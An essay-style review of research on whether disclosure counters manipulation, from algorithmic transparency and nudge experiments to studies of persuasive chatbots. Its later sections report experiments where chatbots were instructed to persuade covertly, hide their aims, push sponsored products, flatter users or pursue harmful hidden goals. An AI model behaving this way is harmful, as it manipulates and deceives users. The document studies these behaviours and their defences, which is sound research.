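Hao Wang's *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) argues that the powerful can advance their own interests by disclosing how an algorithm works. Wang's argument concerns the disclosure that looks least manipulative of the four, since explaining how a system works seems only to inform people.

Wang's main example is the FICO score, which over 90% of American lenders use to judge how likely people are to repay a loan. The public can find out which categories of data go into the score, where the data come from and which details count. Borrowers learn that paying bills late will lower their scores, so they pay on time. According to Wang, they gradually come to see punctual payment as natural and necessary rather than as one of a company's criteria. The score's scientific appearance makes the norm seem objective, so people are less likely to ask whether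 the system is arbitrary or unfair. Lenders get obedient customers who pay interest and rarely default. Wang concludes that the disclosure exploits people's vulnerabilities for the lenders' benefit.

The argument matters because the disclosure in the example is accurate and many borrowers want it. If Wang is right, knowing exactly what a system rewards can make people easier to steer.

Ulrik Franke replied that we could accept this description without thinking that anything bad has happened, since paying bills on time is often good for the borrower too and nobody can reflect on every belief and action. In a 2023 response, Wang agreed that people need not examine everything they do, but insisted that they must be able to when they want to, because democracy depends on that ability. He compared the issue to slavery, which would be unjust even if some slaves were happy. The comparison shows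 that people's contentment does not make a system just, but not that an accurate explanation of an unjust system manipulates anyone.

Klenk makes a similar objection in his 2023 paper. People often follow norms, and it is hard to see why this tendency should count as a vulnerability in itself. Explaining an unfair credit system also doesn't obviously make it worse. The explanation may not free people from the system, but that doesn't mean it harms them, and keeping the rules secret would hardly be better.

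The distinction between harming and failing to benefit is less decisive than Klenk suggests. If borrowers would have rebelled against an unexplained score but accept one with a tidy explanation, the explanation has kept them in an unfair system they would otherwise have escaped, which looks like a harm. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and Klenk says he knows of no detailed research on whether manipulative transparency keeps people from questioning such systems.

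### Explanations chosen for their effect

Klenk thinks Wang is right that transparency can manipulate people but wrong about why. On the indifference view, whether an explanation of an algorithm is manipulative depends on why the company chose to explain it that way. Suppose a lender can explain its credit score in a text or a video. The same video would be manipulative if the lender chose it to make users like the company, but not if the lender chose it because people learn more from videos.

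A company's reason for explaining its algorithm does not settle whether the explanation is manipulative. A company might explain its algorithm because it believes this is morally right but choose a manipulative way of doing so, or it could sell explanations for profit without manipulating anyone. Wang and Sax, in *Transparency-as-a-Service (TaaS)*, describe a possible trend of companies selling partial transparency, or help with gaming their algorithms, as a premium service, with the dating app Tinder's "Concierge" as an early example. Such a service would be objectionable if the company kept its system obscure in order to sell the service. But on Klenk's view, the explanation itself would not be manipulative if the company chose it because it would show customers what to do.

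Klenk probably goes too far when he counts it as manipulation for a company to publish an explanation just to satisfy a regulator, or because its software included the feature. Such a company is indifferent to users' reasons, but his first condition also requires it to be trying to get users to do, think or feel something, and it may not care what users make of the explanation. In that case the company is negligent rather than manipulative, though its users can end up just as badly informed.

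His example in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency* (2024) is more convincing. An organisation explains its credit-rating algorithm partly to build users' trust, but does not design the explanation to show them why the algorithm deserves it. Both conditions apply, because the organisation wants users' trust and would be satisfied with any explanation that produced it.

Klenk wrote that paper in reply to Franke's *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty* (2024), which connects worries about manipulative transparency with Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative and positive liberty. Negative liberty is freedom from outside constraints, and positive liberty is living according to one's "higher self". Berlin feared that people in power would claim to know what others' higher selves wanted. Franke sees a similar danger in requiring companies to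 improve users' decisions, because someone has to decide what counts as an improvement.

Klenk answers that his view concerns how people influence one another and does not tell anyone what to believe or want. Revealing reasons can simply mean giving people information they can use. "The output of the algorithm determines your credit rating" is accurate, but it is useless to someone who doesn't know what a credit rating is. He adds that calling an explanation manipulative does not settle whether anyone should ban it. This reply answers the charge that his definition is authoritarian, but Franke's worry still applies when a regulator tries to use the definition. The regulator would have to decide which facts about a credit score give borrowers reasons, and a borrower who wants a loan would answer differently from a campaigner who wants to abolish credit scores.

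Users may be unable to tell an explanation that builds trust by informing them from one that only builds trust. Chatbots make this worse, because a model that learned from human approval that confident, authoritative answers do well may also learn to give confident, authoritative explanations, whether or not they are correct. Carroll and colleagues mention several ways researchers assess whether people understand a system, including whether they can predict what it will do and whether they trust it to the right degree. These are better measures than trust alone, because an explanation that helps people judge a system should make them trust it less when it is wrong, while one that a company chose only to build trust might not.

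An accurate disclosure may also not matter to people. Klenk cites work by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021) indicating that telling people an advert is personalised does not significantly change their decisions. He infers that a company that cares about users' reasons has to engage with how users see things, not just publish the facts.

The companion app's explanation of itself could fail in either way. Suppose the assistant truthfully explains how its operator trained it, and the user understands, but the operator tested five accurate versions of the explanation and chose the one that kept people on the app longest. On Klenk's view, the explanation is another manipulative tactic, chosen in the same way as "I'll miss you". The assistant could also disclose the test, but the operator could choose the wording of that disclosure the same way.

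## Whether nudges still work when people are told about them

According to the causal claim, manipulative methods stop working once people fully understand them. Nudges are a good first test because researchers can add a warning and count how many people still go along. Not all nudges are manipulative, but many exploit habits that nobody would defend, such as taking whatever food comes first in the line. If people keep doing this after a clear warning, it is possible to exploit a bias openly.

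### Nudging in the dark

In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008), the philosopher Luc Bovens conjectured that nudges "work best in the dark". One of his examples is a school cafeteria that puts healthy snacks first because students tend to take what they see first. Another is Save More Tomorrow, a scheme that asks employees to commit next year's pay rise to their pensions, since people find it harder to part with money they already have. Bovens thought both might work less well if someone explained them to the students and employees.

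Bovens's reason is close to the argument that a trick ought to fail once it is admitted. Nobody thinks a snack is better because it comes first, so a student who realises she chose it for that reason will tend to correct herself. Bovens also describes people who add an expensive radio when they buy a new car, though they would never pay so much for the same radio a day later. When someone points this out, they may try to be more consistent, either by declining the radio or by deciding that it would be worth buying the next day too.

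Bovens distinguishes between announcing a general policy of nudging, which he calls type interference transparency, and being open about each particular nudge, which he calls token interference transparency. A government could announce that it was going to fight obesity by inserting subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into television programmes, but viewers could never tell when the policy was affecting them. The cafeteria could be open about its particular nudge by putting up a billboard explaining why the healthy snacks come first. Bovens expected the billboard to weaken the nudge, so he proposed a compromise in which the authorities need not flag every nudge, but a watchful person must be able to spot each one. This would allow the cafeteria's arrangement of food, which students can see, but rule out subliminal pictures. Of the measures Bovens describes, only the billboard comes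 close to full transparency.

De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that a nudge can be easy to resist even for someone who could not easily become aware of it. For example, a student who came in for cake may walk past the fruit without wondering why it is there. Their argument does not settle whether people who understand a nudge can resist it, as the causal claim requires.

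### A default on a medical form

Most of the experiments use defaults, which are the options that take effect if a person does nothing. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested them on advance directives, documents in which people say what medical treatment they would want if they were too ill to speak for themselves. The participants were alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the New York Times, aged about 50 on average, and their choices were hypothetical. (The paper gives the number of participants as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.)

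Each participant filled in an online form that asked whether their overall goal was to live as long as possible or to avoid pain. It then asked about five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube, and participants could accept each one, refuse it or leave the decision to someone else. On some forms, chosen at random, the researchers had already ticked the answers that favoured comfort, and on the rest, the answers that favoured prolonging life. To change an answer, participants had to tick another one and initial it.

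Some participants read a warning before they filled in the first form, and the others read it afterwards. The warning described defaults as "decisions that go into effect if people don't take actions to do something different". It also listed the answers that would already be ticked for each of two groups. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

The table shows how often participants chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

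| | Comfort ticked on first form | Prolonging life ticked on first form | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, after the warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, warned after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |
| Second form, warned before the first | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 points |

In a study by Loewenstein and colleagues, defaults still influenced people who had read a warning about them first, but less strongly. The difference between the two defaults was over 40% smaller among these people. It was still statistically significant for the five treatments together, but only for dialysis when each treatment was tested separately. The paper's conclusion that policymakers could disclose nudges with little loss of effect understates this loss.

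Most of the change came from people whose forms had prolonging life already ticked. They chose comfort 11 percentage points more often if they had read the warning. More than three-quarters of every group gave comfort as their overall goal, whichever answer the researchers had ticked. So the warning may have helped people who would otherwise have chosen something they didn't want, while the default did not change a preference they held firmly.

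Participants were warned that some answers would already be ticked, but not that people tend to leave ticked answers alone, so the warning did not quite disclose the full tactic.

### Adding up the experiments

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. It did not include the advance-directive experiment. In the 55 results that measured behaviour, people followed disclosed nudges slightly more often than undisclosed ones, by an average of 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). If half the people in an experiment followed an undisclosed nudge, a difference of this size would mean that about 55% followed the disclosed one.

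This is the opposite of what Bovens predicted, but the increase depends on how the studies are analyzed. Smaller studies tended to report larger benefits from disclosure, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Two statistical corrections for this problem moved the average effect just below zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. Disclosure also made no significant difference when Bruns and colleagues looked only at studies that included a group with no nudge. Researchers need such a group to tell whether the nudge worked in the first place, because if it didn't, disclosure had no effect to remove.

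Bruns and colleagues also looked for features of a study that might change the effect of disclosure. The average benefit of disclosure was 0.13 online and 0.01 in laboratories. It was 0.16 for nudges that rearranged the options and slightly negative for nudges that changed the information people received. It was close to zero in studies about health, the environment or helping others, and 0.23 in a mixed category labelled "other". None of these differences was statistically significant, so they are only hints. In several experiments in the "other" category, the disclosure asked participants to help the researchers, which may have inflated the average.

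The main limitation is that the experiments were so similar. Of the 117 results, 103 involved defaults, and only two came from field experiments. We can't infer from them that guilt or flattery still works when people are told about it, and a companion app relies on such appeals far more than on defaults.

### What participants read and understood

Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed many of the same experiments and agreed that disclosure rarely makes a nudge less effective. But in one study, a default led 62% of participants to give part of a 50-cent bonus to charity, compared with 50% when they read a disclosure. In another, disclosure weakened a nudge that used other people's choices to steer participants towards a risky lottery.

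Michaelsen's main concern is with the disclosures used in the experiments. He suggests that a disclosure meant to prevent manipulation should at least make clear that a nudge is present and what it steers people towards. Some disclosures left out one of these facts. Others added their own pressure, such as the message that by going along with the nudge, "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives".

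Participants may well take the disclosure message as a plea. The most common task in these experiments was to answer extra survey questions without pay, which directly benefited the researchers. Many participants came from online panels, where researchers approve their work and decide whether they get paid. Michaelsen describes a study that tested a disclosure message without the default and found that the message influenced people by itself, apparently more than the default did. He calls the combination of message and default a "double nudge". If the message makes up for any influence the default loses, disclosure will appear to have had no effect.

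Many participants also failed to take in what they read. In several studies, about half of them or fewer could correctly answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. In two experiments with a preselected option, about a third of participants noticed the preselection without help, and almost 60% noticed it when a disclosure pointed it out. Even if noticing a default made people completely immune to it, that rise in awareness would still leave the default with about three-fifths of its original effect, and a small experiment could easily fail to detect the reduction.

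People often notice a nudge even when nobody has disclosed it. In one study, 71% of students noticed an undisclosed default, and most of them recognised it as an attempt to influence them. This may help explain why disclosing the default changed little.

A few studies checked which participants were aware of the nudge, and those who were seemed to behave much like the rest. This is better evidence against the causal claim, though people who notice a nudge may differ in other ways from those who don't. Michaelsen concludes that Bovens was wrong about what happens when people are told about a nudge, but that we know less about what happens when they are aware of it. Full transparency requires understanding, so the evidence about awareness matters most for the causal claim.

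The stakes were also low. Participants usually gave up a little time or some money they had just received, or made a hypothetical choice, so they may not have cared enough to resist the nudge. Someone who learned that a company had used a default to sell her an expensive pension might try harder.

### Resistance to being pushed

Disclosure may backfire because of reactance, the tendency to push back when someone seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) looked for this in an experiment with a default for climate protection and found no evidence that reactance changed how people responded to disclosure. Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2025), in *Nudging*, ran a similar experiment online and also recorded how long people took to decide.

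In the experiment reported in an earlier version of the paper (Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt, 2023), researchers asked 623 people to divide €10 between themselves and an environmental foundation, and actually carried out one in ten of the decisions. Some participants saw the donation preset to €10. Some of them also read that the researchers had preselected this amount, based on scientific findings, to get the largest possible donations.

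On average, participants gave €4.13 with no default, €4.27 with the undisclosed €10 default and €4.89 with the disclosed one, and these differences were not statistically significant. Disclosure did not reduce donations, but the undisclosed default had hardly raised them.

The results differed between quick and slow deciders. Among the slower half, 13% gave the full €10 when the default was undisclosed and 30% when it was disclosed. Among the faster half, about a quarter gave the full amount in both cases. Slower participants were more likely to abandon the default if they scored high on a questionnaire about reactance. The average can therefore stay the same even when some people respond well to candour and others resist. But the researchers did not control how long anyone took, and people who think for longer may also be more generous or more conscientious. The resistance was also not clearly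 a response to the disclosure, since reactant people who took their time tended to leave the undisclosed default too.

Staff in a Belgian government office resisted a nudge more when it was secret than when it was explained. For *Defaults at Work* (2025), Celis, Dirix and colleagues raised adjustable desks to standing height every night so that staff found them that way in the morning. The share of staff who stood while working rose from 1.82% to 4.93%. Nobody had explained the desks, and some employees decided that the cleaners were protesting about full wastepaper baskets. Three made formal complaints of workplace bullying. The researchers later explained the intervention by email and raised the desks again, and 11.25% of staff stood.

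Celis and colleagues take this as direct evidence against Bovens, but it is weaker than that because the open version always came second and included a sign on each desk asking people to leave it at standing height. A polite request from an employer itself influences staff, and those who complied also set the default for whoever used the desk next. Still, the experiment suggests that people who notice an unexplained nudge may imagine a worse motive than the real one.

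### Whether people feel less free

Telling people about a nudge seems to have little effect on whether they feel it has reduced their autonomy. In the experiments Michaelsen reviewed, participants who read a disclosure generally felt as autonomous, and as satisfied with their choices, as those who did not. Most studies found that disclosure did not make a default seem more manipulative, though one found a small increase. Some found that people thought worse of whoever had set the default if they learned about it only afterwards.

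In surveys, people who read descriptions of nudges say they prefer open ones. But these surveys usually compared different policies, such as automatically enrolling employees in a medical plan versus telling them about its benefits. Respondents may just have preferred information to automatic enrolment.

Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024) found clearer evidence of resentment in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*. They asked 1,518 people in the United Kingdom whether they consented to nudging, and 29% refused. They nudged everyone anyway, by presetting a £2 donation to charity, and then told the participants so. Of those who had refused, 66% kept the preset amount, compared with 68% of those who had agreed. After learning what had happened, only 7% of those who had refused and 6% of those who had agreed wanted to change their donations. Yet on scales from 0 to 10, the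 people who had refused reported about 1.3 points more resentment and 1.6 points less happiness than those who had agreed.

People who refuse such requests may be less happy anyway, although the difference remained when the researchers compared people with similar characteristics. Everyone faced a default, so the study also can't show how much the default changed either group's donations. But it shows that people can resent an influence and still leave its result in place, so an operator that looked only at users' behavior would miss the resentment.

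A participant's feeling that she chose freely is also weak evidence that she did. If she misunderstood the disclosure, she may report that nothing interfered with her choice because she still doesn't know how the nudge affected it.

### Inertia or advice?

Even if a default keeps its full effect on people who understand it, this would not show that manipulation works when it is disclosed, because people can have good or bad reasons for sticking with a default.

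A patient who sees that her hospital has already ticked the "comfort" box may take it as a recommendation. If the hospital explains that its doctors ticked it because they think comfort is best for most patients, she has a better reason to keep that choice. The explanation turns a hint into honest advice, and if she follows it, the hospital has persuaded her.

Another patient may leave the box ticked out of inertia, because changing it is a nuisance or because she would rather not think about dying. The explanation gives her no new reason to keep the default. If she understands the explanation and would prefer the other option but still does nothing, the hospital has benefited from a weakness she can see. Only cases like this are evidence that open manipulation can succeed, and only if the choice matters to her, since leaving a box ticked can be sensible when little depends on it.

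The effects described by the two explanations can also offset each other. Bruns and colleagues cite Michaelsen and Sunstein's suggestion that disclosure may reduce inertia by making people think about the choice, while its wording affects whether they see the default as a recommendation. If disclosure weakens inertia but makes the default seem more like a recommendation, the average effect may stay the same. The causal claim could then be true of inertia even though the default worked as well with disclosure as without it.

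A company might preselect the option that earns it the most and let customers mistake the default for advice. That could well be manipulation, but it depends on customers having a false belief about the company's motive, which telling them the purpose of the default would correct.

The advance-directive experiment partly separates the effect of advice from that of inertia. Participants knew that other people's forms had the opposite answers ticked, so they had little reason to treat their own as a recommendation. The second form had nothing ticked, so changing an answer took no more effort than repeating it, yet a difference of 8 to 11 points remained. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people may have been too mentally lazy to reconsider, or may have wanted to be consistent. The ticked answers may also have led them to think about the treatments differently. If so, some may have acted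 on reasons they would still endorse, although a different form might have led them to different reasons.

To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to vary who sets the default and how hard it is to change. Participants could say which of two pension plans they prefer, then make a real choice between them some weeks later. Some would get a default chosen by an independent adviser, some by a coin toss, and some by a company that admits it earns more if they keep the default. In each group, some people would have to fill in a short form to switch, while others would just click on the plan they want. Further groups would have an undisclosed default, no default, or a plain recommendation with nothing preselected.

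If people treat defaults as advice, the coin toss and the company's default should have little effect, and the plain recommendation should work about as well as the adviser's default. If inertia is responsible, any default should work, and work better when switching takes more effort. The company's default would be the real test of the causal claim, because a coin toss involves no intent to influence anyone.

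The researchers would also need to know whether participants understood the disclosure. Michaelsen warns that excluding people who fail a check can distort the results if the check is harder in some groups than in others, and he suggests testing comprehension beforehand on a separate sample. The clearest evidence that manipulation can work in the open would come from people who still wanted the other plan and could explain that the company was counting on their inertia. Full transparency would have failed to protect them if they stayed with the company's plan more often than similar people with no default chose it.

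## Experiments on telling users what a persuasive chatbot is doing

Unlike a default, a chatbot can respond to people by arguing with them, flattering them and answering their objections. Several recent experiments have compared people who learn what a chatbot is, or what it is trying to do, with people who don't. Telling people that they are dealing with an AI usually makes little difference, but telling them that it is trying to change their minds can halve its persuasive effect in some settings.

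### Labels that only identify the AI

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a short message written by the AI model GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label (a difference of 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

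Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed what it said about the author, and only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so disbelief and prior knowledge do not explain why the label failed. The label called the AI an expert, which may have offset any distrust of machines. Older participants were an exception, since messages labeled as AI-written persuaded them about 3 points less than messages labeled as human-written.

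In conversation, too, knowing that an argument comes from an AI may make little difference to how persuasive it is. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, recruited 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or some other claim that experts reject. The researchers described GPT-4o to them as either an AI or an "expert", and it then argued against the belief in a short chat. People's confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other claims, and the description made no significant difference. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45% later wrote about it as a person and 21% suspected an AI.

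*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure with beliefs about COVID-19 and found a different result. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by nearly twice as much among people who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral. However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they had talked to a human, and who may have been harder to persuade in general. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their health is at stake, or that people have grown warier of chatbots.

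Both of these experiments compared the AI label with a misleading description. Most people who use a chatbot already know what it is, so a label would not correct a false belief. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because chatbots had been especially persuasive on them in an earlier study. One group saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it, both stating that the chatbot was an AI. Attitudes shifted by 13.1 points in this group and by 12.6 points in a group that saw neither. The experiment was large enough to rule out any effect of the label above 3.7 points.

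Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it. But at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one.

### Revealing what the chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the same card with more information. A highlighted box began, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion," and named the position the chatbot would argue for. The card added that the chatbot would use facts, evidence and expert opinions, and that it had instructions not to reveal its aim during the conversation. It also quoted the main part of those instructions. People had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner reminded them of the chatbot's purpose throughout the conversation.

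In this group, attitudes shifted by 6.3 points, half as much as with no disclosure. The researchers estimated a reduction for all 60 policies. After the two compulsory rounds, people in this group wrote slightly more messages than people who had read no disclosure, so the reduction was not simply due to cutting the conversation short. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties for it. The experiment did not let people ignore the chatbot, as some of them presumably would have in ordinary life.

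The card disclosed the chatbot's purpose and tactics and exposed an attempt at concealment, so we can't tell from the experiment which part mattered. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a similar result with much less information. They warned people that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. The warning was general and did not describe the particular chatbot.

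In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with a chatbot that used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers measured their attitudes and asked which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation. A warning about the chatbot reduced the change in attitudes by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of fifteen contested issues, such as the death penalty. A general warning reduced the change in attitudes by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance. The reduction was 3.50 points in a group that was also told which side the chatbot would argue for.

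Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). They found no sign that this percentage differed between factual and emotional appeals or between topics. This is some evidence that warnings help against emotional appeals, but only one part of one experiment tested such appeals, and an emotional argument for building more flats is not much like a chatbot telling a user "I'll miss you."

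Naming the chatbot's side added surprisingly little, possibly because people who know a chatbot may be one-sided can soon work out which side it is on. The second experiment was also too small to rule out a difference of a few points between the two warnings.

### Why knowing the motive helps

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain their result with the persuasion knowledge model, a model from consumer research that Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. According to the model, people learn over their lives how others try to influence them, and they use this knowledge when they recognise an attempt. Suppose a friend recommends a restaurant, and you then find out that she owns a share in it. The food may be as good as she says, but you now have another explanation for her praise, so it is weaker evidence that the food is good.

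On this account, a disclosure works if it reveals a motive people were not already aware of. They then recognise the chatbot's messages as attempts to persuade them, and discount its arguments or look for counterarguments. An identity label doesn't reveal a motive. The account also explains why a general warning might be enough, since people who suspect a motive can use what they already know about salesmen and politicians.

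Psychologists have long studied forewarning, which means telling people in advance that someone will try to persuade them. Smith and colleagues relied on a review by Banas and Rains when planning their experiment on the DISARM interface. In that review, forewarning and related techniques increased resistance to persuasion by roughly 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. The purpose disclosure in the British experiment reduced persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations, so warning people about a chatbot seems somewhat less effective than the techniques in the older research.

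Participants' answers after the British experiment fit the model. On a seven-point scale, those who had read about the chatbot's purpose scored 0.71 points higher on awareness that someone had tried to persuade them and 0.49 points higher on arguing back in their heads. They were not noticeably angrier. But participants answered these questions after reporting their attitudes, so some who had not changed their minds may have concluded that they had argued back.

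Conversation transcripts give more direct evidence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the view that most academic economists hold. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning made ChatGPT 28% less effective at correcting the misconception. People who had read it wrote more and argued more, as the model predicts.

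This experiment also shows a drawback of relying on suspicion. The chatbot was trying to correct mistaken beliefs, and the warning helped people keep them. A speaker's motive gives people a reason to distrust good arguments as well as bad ones, so when a warning reduces a chatbot's influence, we can't assume that people are judging its arguments better.

### Sponsored books

Knowing about a chatbot's motive hardly helped shoppers in one large experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers treated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

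With an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%.

Another group read that the persuasive chatbot would promote some of the books before using it, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. The drop of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant, but the margin of error includes a real drop of as much as 12 points. The comparison is also less reliable because the people with and without labels took part in separate experiments a few weeks apart.

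A chatbot told to hide its intent did worse, with 40.7% of people choosing a sponsored book. To avoid being noticed, it had to promote the sponsored books less heavily. It wrote only 29 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, while the openly persuasive chatbots wrote over 60 more. A bookseller who cared only about promoting sponsored books would therefore have done better to show the labels and let the chatbot promote those books as strongly as it could.

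Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The researchers scored each person by the share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting anyone who had noticed no bias as zero. The average score was 17.9% with the persuasive chatbot, 9.5% when it hid its intent, and 35.1% with the warning and labels. Most of the low scores came from people who had noticed no bias. Without labels, only 22.3% of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but the books they named were usually sponsored.

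Oddly, people who had seen the labels did not score much higher. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these participants noticed which books were sponsored but did not connect this with the advice they were getting. If so, they read the disclosure but did not understand it in the way full transparency requires.

Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. But most people in every group took the dollar, even though the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so few can have been very attached to their choice.

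The researchers next explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot. That is roughly one in seven of those who had first decided to keep it, so most still wanted their book after learning how the chatbot had promoted it. The share fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and hardly changed with the search engine.

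People who had seen the warning and labels reacted to the explanation just as strongly as people who had seen neither, which suggests that the labels had left out something that mattered to them. (The researchers also described the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, and that alone may have put some people off.)

The labels didn't disclose how the chatbot treated the other books. The chatbot praised nearly all the sponsored books, but people were most likely to choose one when it had also expressed reservations about the alternatives or described them in a flat, perfunctory way. A label on a sponsored thriller gives a shopper reason to discount the praise for it, but doesn't alert her that the unlabeled thriller beside it may be better than the chatbot made it sound.

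Shoppers may also have less reason to resist than people defending a political view, such as support for the death penalty, because they may not have a particular book in mind. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average no worse than the rest. A shopper could therefore fully understand the chatbot's motive and reasonably decide that it didn't matter.

### Flattery with a warning attached

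A sycophantic chatbot gives users even less to argue with, because it flatters them and agrees with them even when they are wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified.

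One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI. A third group read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth read this and a warning that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

The identity label had no detectable effect. Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning significantly changed how right people thought they had been, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

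The paper's title draws too sharp a contrast between these results. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 reduction in the chatbot's perceived objectivity. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and their confidence intervals include effects of that size. The result for making amends is firmer, at least for the longer warning, which could have increased people's willingness by at most about 0.09. The experiment also didn't include a chatbot that did not flatter people, so we can't tell what share of the flattery's influence a small reduction would be.

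Other evidence also suggests that people can lower their opinion of a chatbot and still be influenced by it. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), participants learned halfway through the experiment that a chatbot had been secretly adapting to signals from their bodies. They then rated it as less persuasive, but the direction of their attitude change did not clearly differ. Everyone learned this at the same point, so the lower ratings may just reflect boredom.

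Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, and the warnings did not reduce those feelings. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. Another possible explanation comes from the persuasion knowledge model. If people resist a message by arguing against it, a user would have to argue against her own views to resist a chatbot that agrees with her.

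The wording of the warning gives her little reason to do this. A user who is sure she was right can accept that the chatbot would have agreed with her even if she had been wrong, and still think it happened to be correct this time. Orchinik and Rand's general warning was no more specific, but their chatbot usually argued against what people already thought, so many users were probably glad of a reason to dismiss it. Telling the user that someone had instructed the chatbot to take her side, whatever she had done, might have worked better, because her friends' opinions would then be worth more than the chatbot's agreement.

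### Naming tactics as the chatbot uses them

The most detailed disclosures came from DISARM, the interface that flags a chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during a conversation. Smith and colleagues tested it on 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The researchers had given the chatbot a harmful aim, such as steering people who asked about managing money towards risky decisions, and told it never to reveal it.

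About half of the participants used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and tags appeared under the replies in which it had used a tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed them the tactic's name, how it might be affecting them, and the hidden incentive behind it.

People's beliefs moved towards the chatbot's aim by an average of 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. People who had seen the disclosures also thought much less of the chatbot's honesty and intentions, but about 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than one in twenty challenged the chatbot's motives.

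This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, but it is unclear how much came from naming the tactics. DISARM also revealed the chatbot's aims, and disclosing the chatbot's purpose had a large effect in the political experiments even without running commentary. Some participants may also have reported less change in their beliefs because they did not want to admit that a chatbot with a warning under its messages had fooled them.

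DISARM took its tags from a private plan that the chatbot wrote before each reply, naming the tactic and incentive it would use. An interface outside the laboratory would not have such a plan to draw on. Smith and colleagues had also tried to identify tactics from the conversation alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, and their agreement with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, little better than chance, and the team gave up on it.

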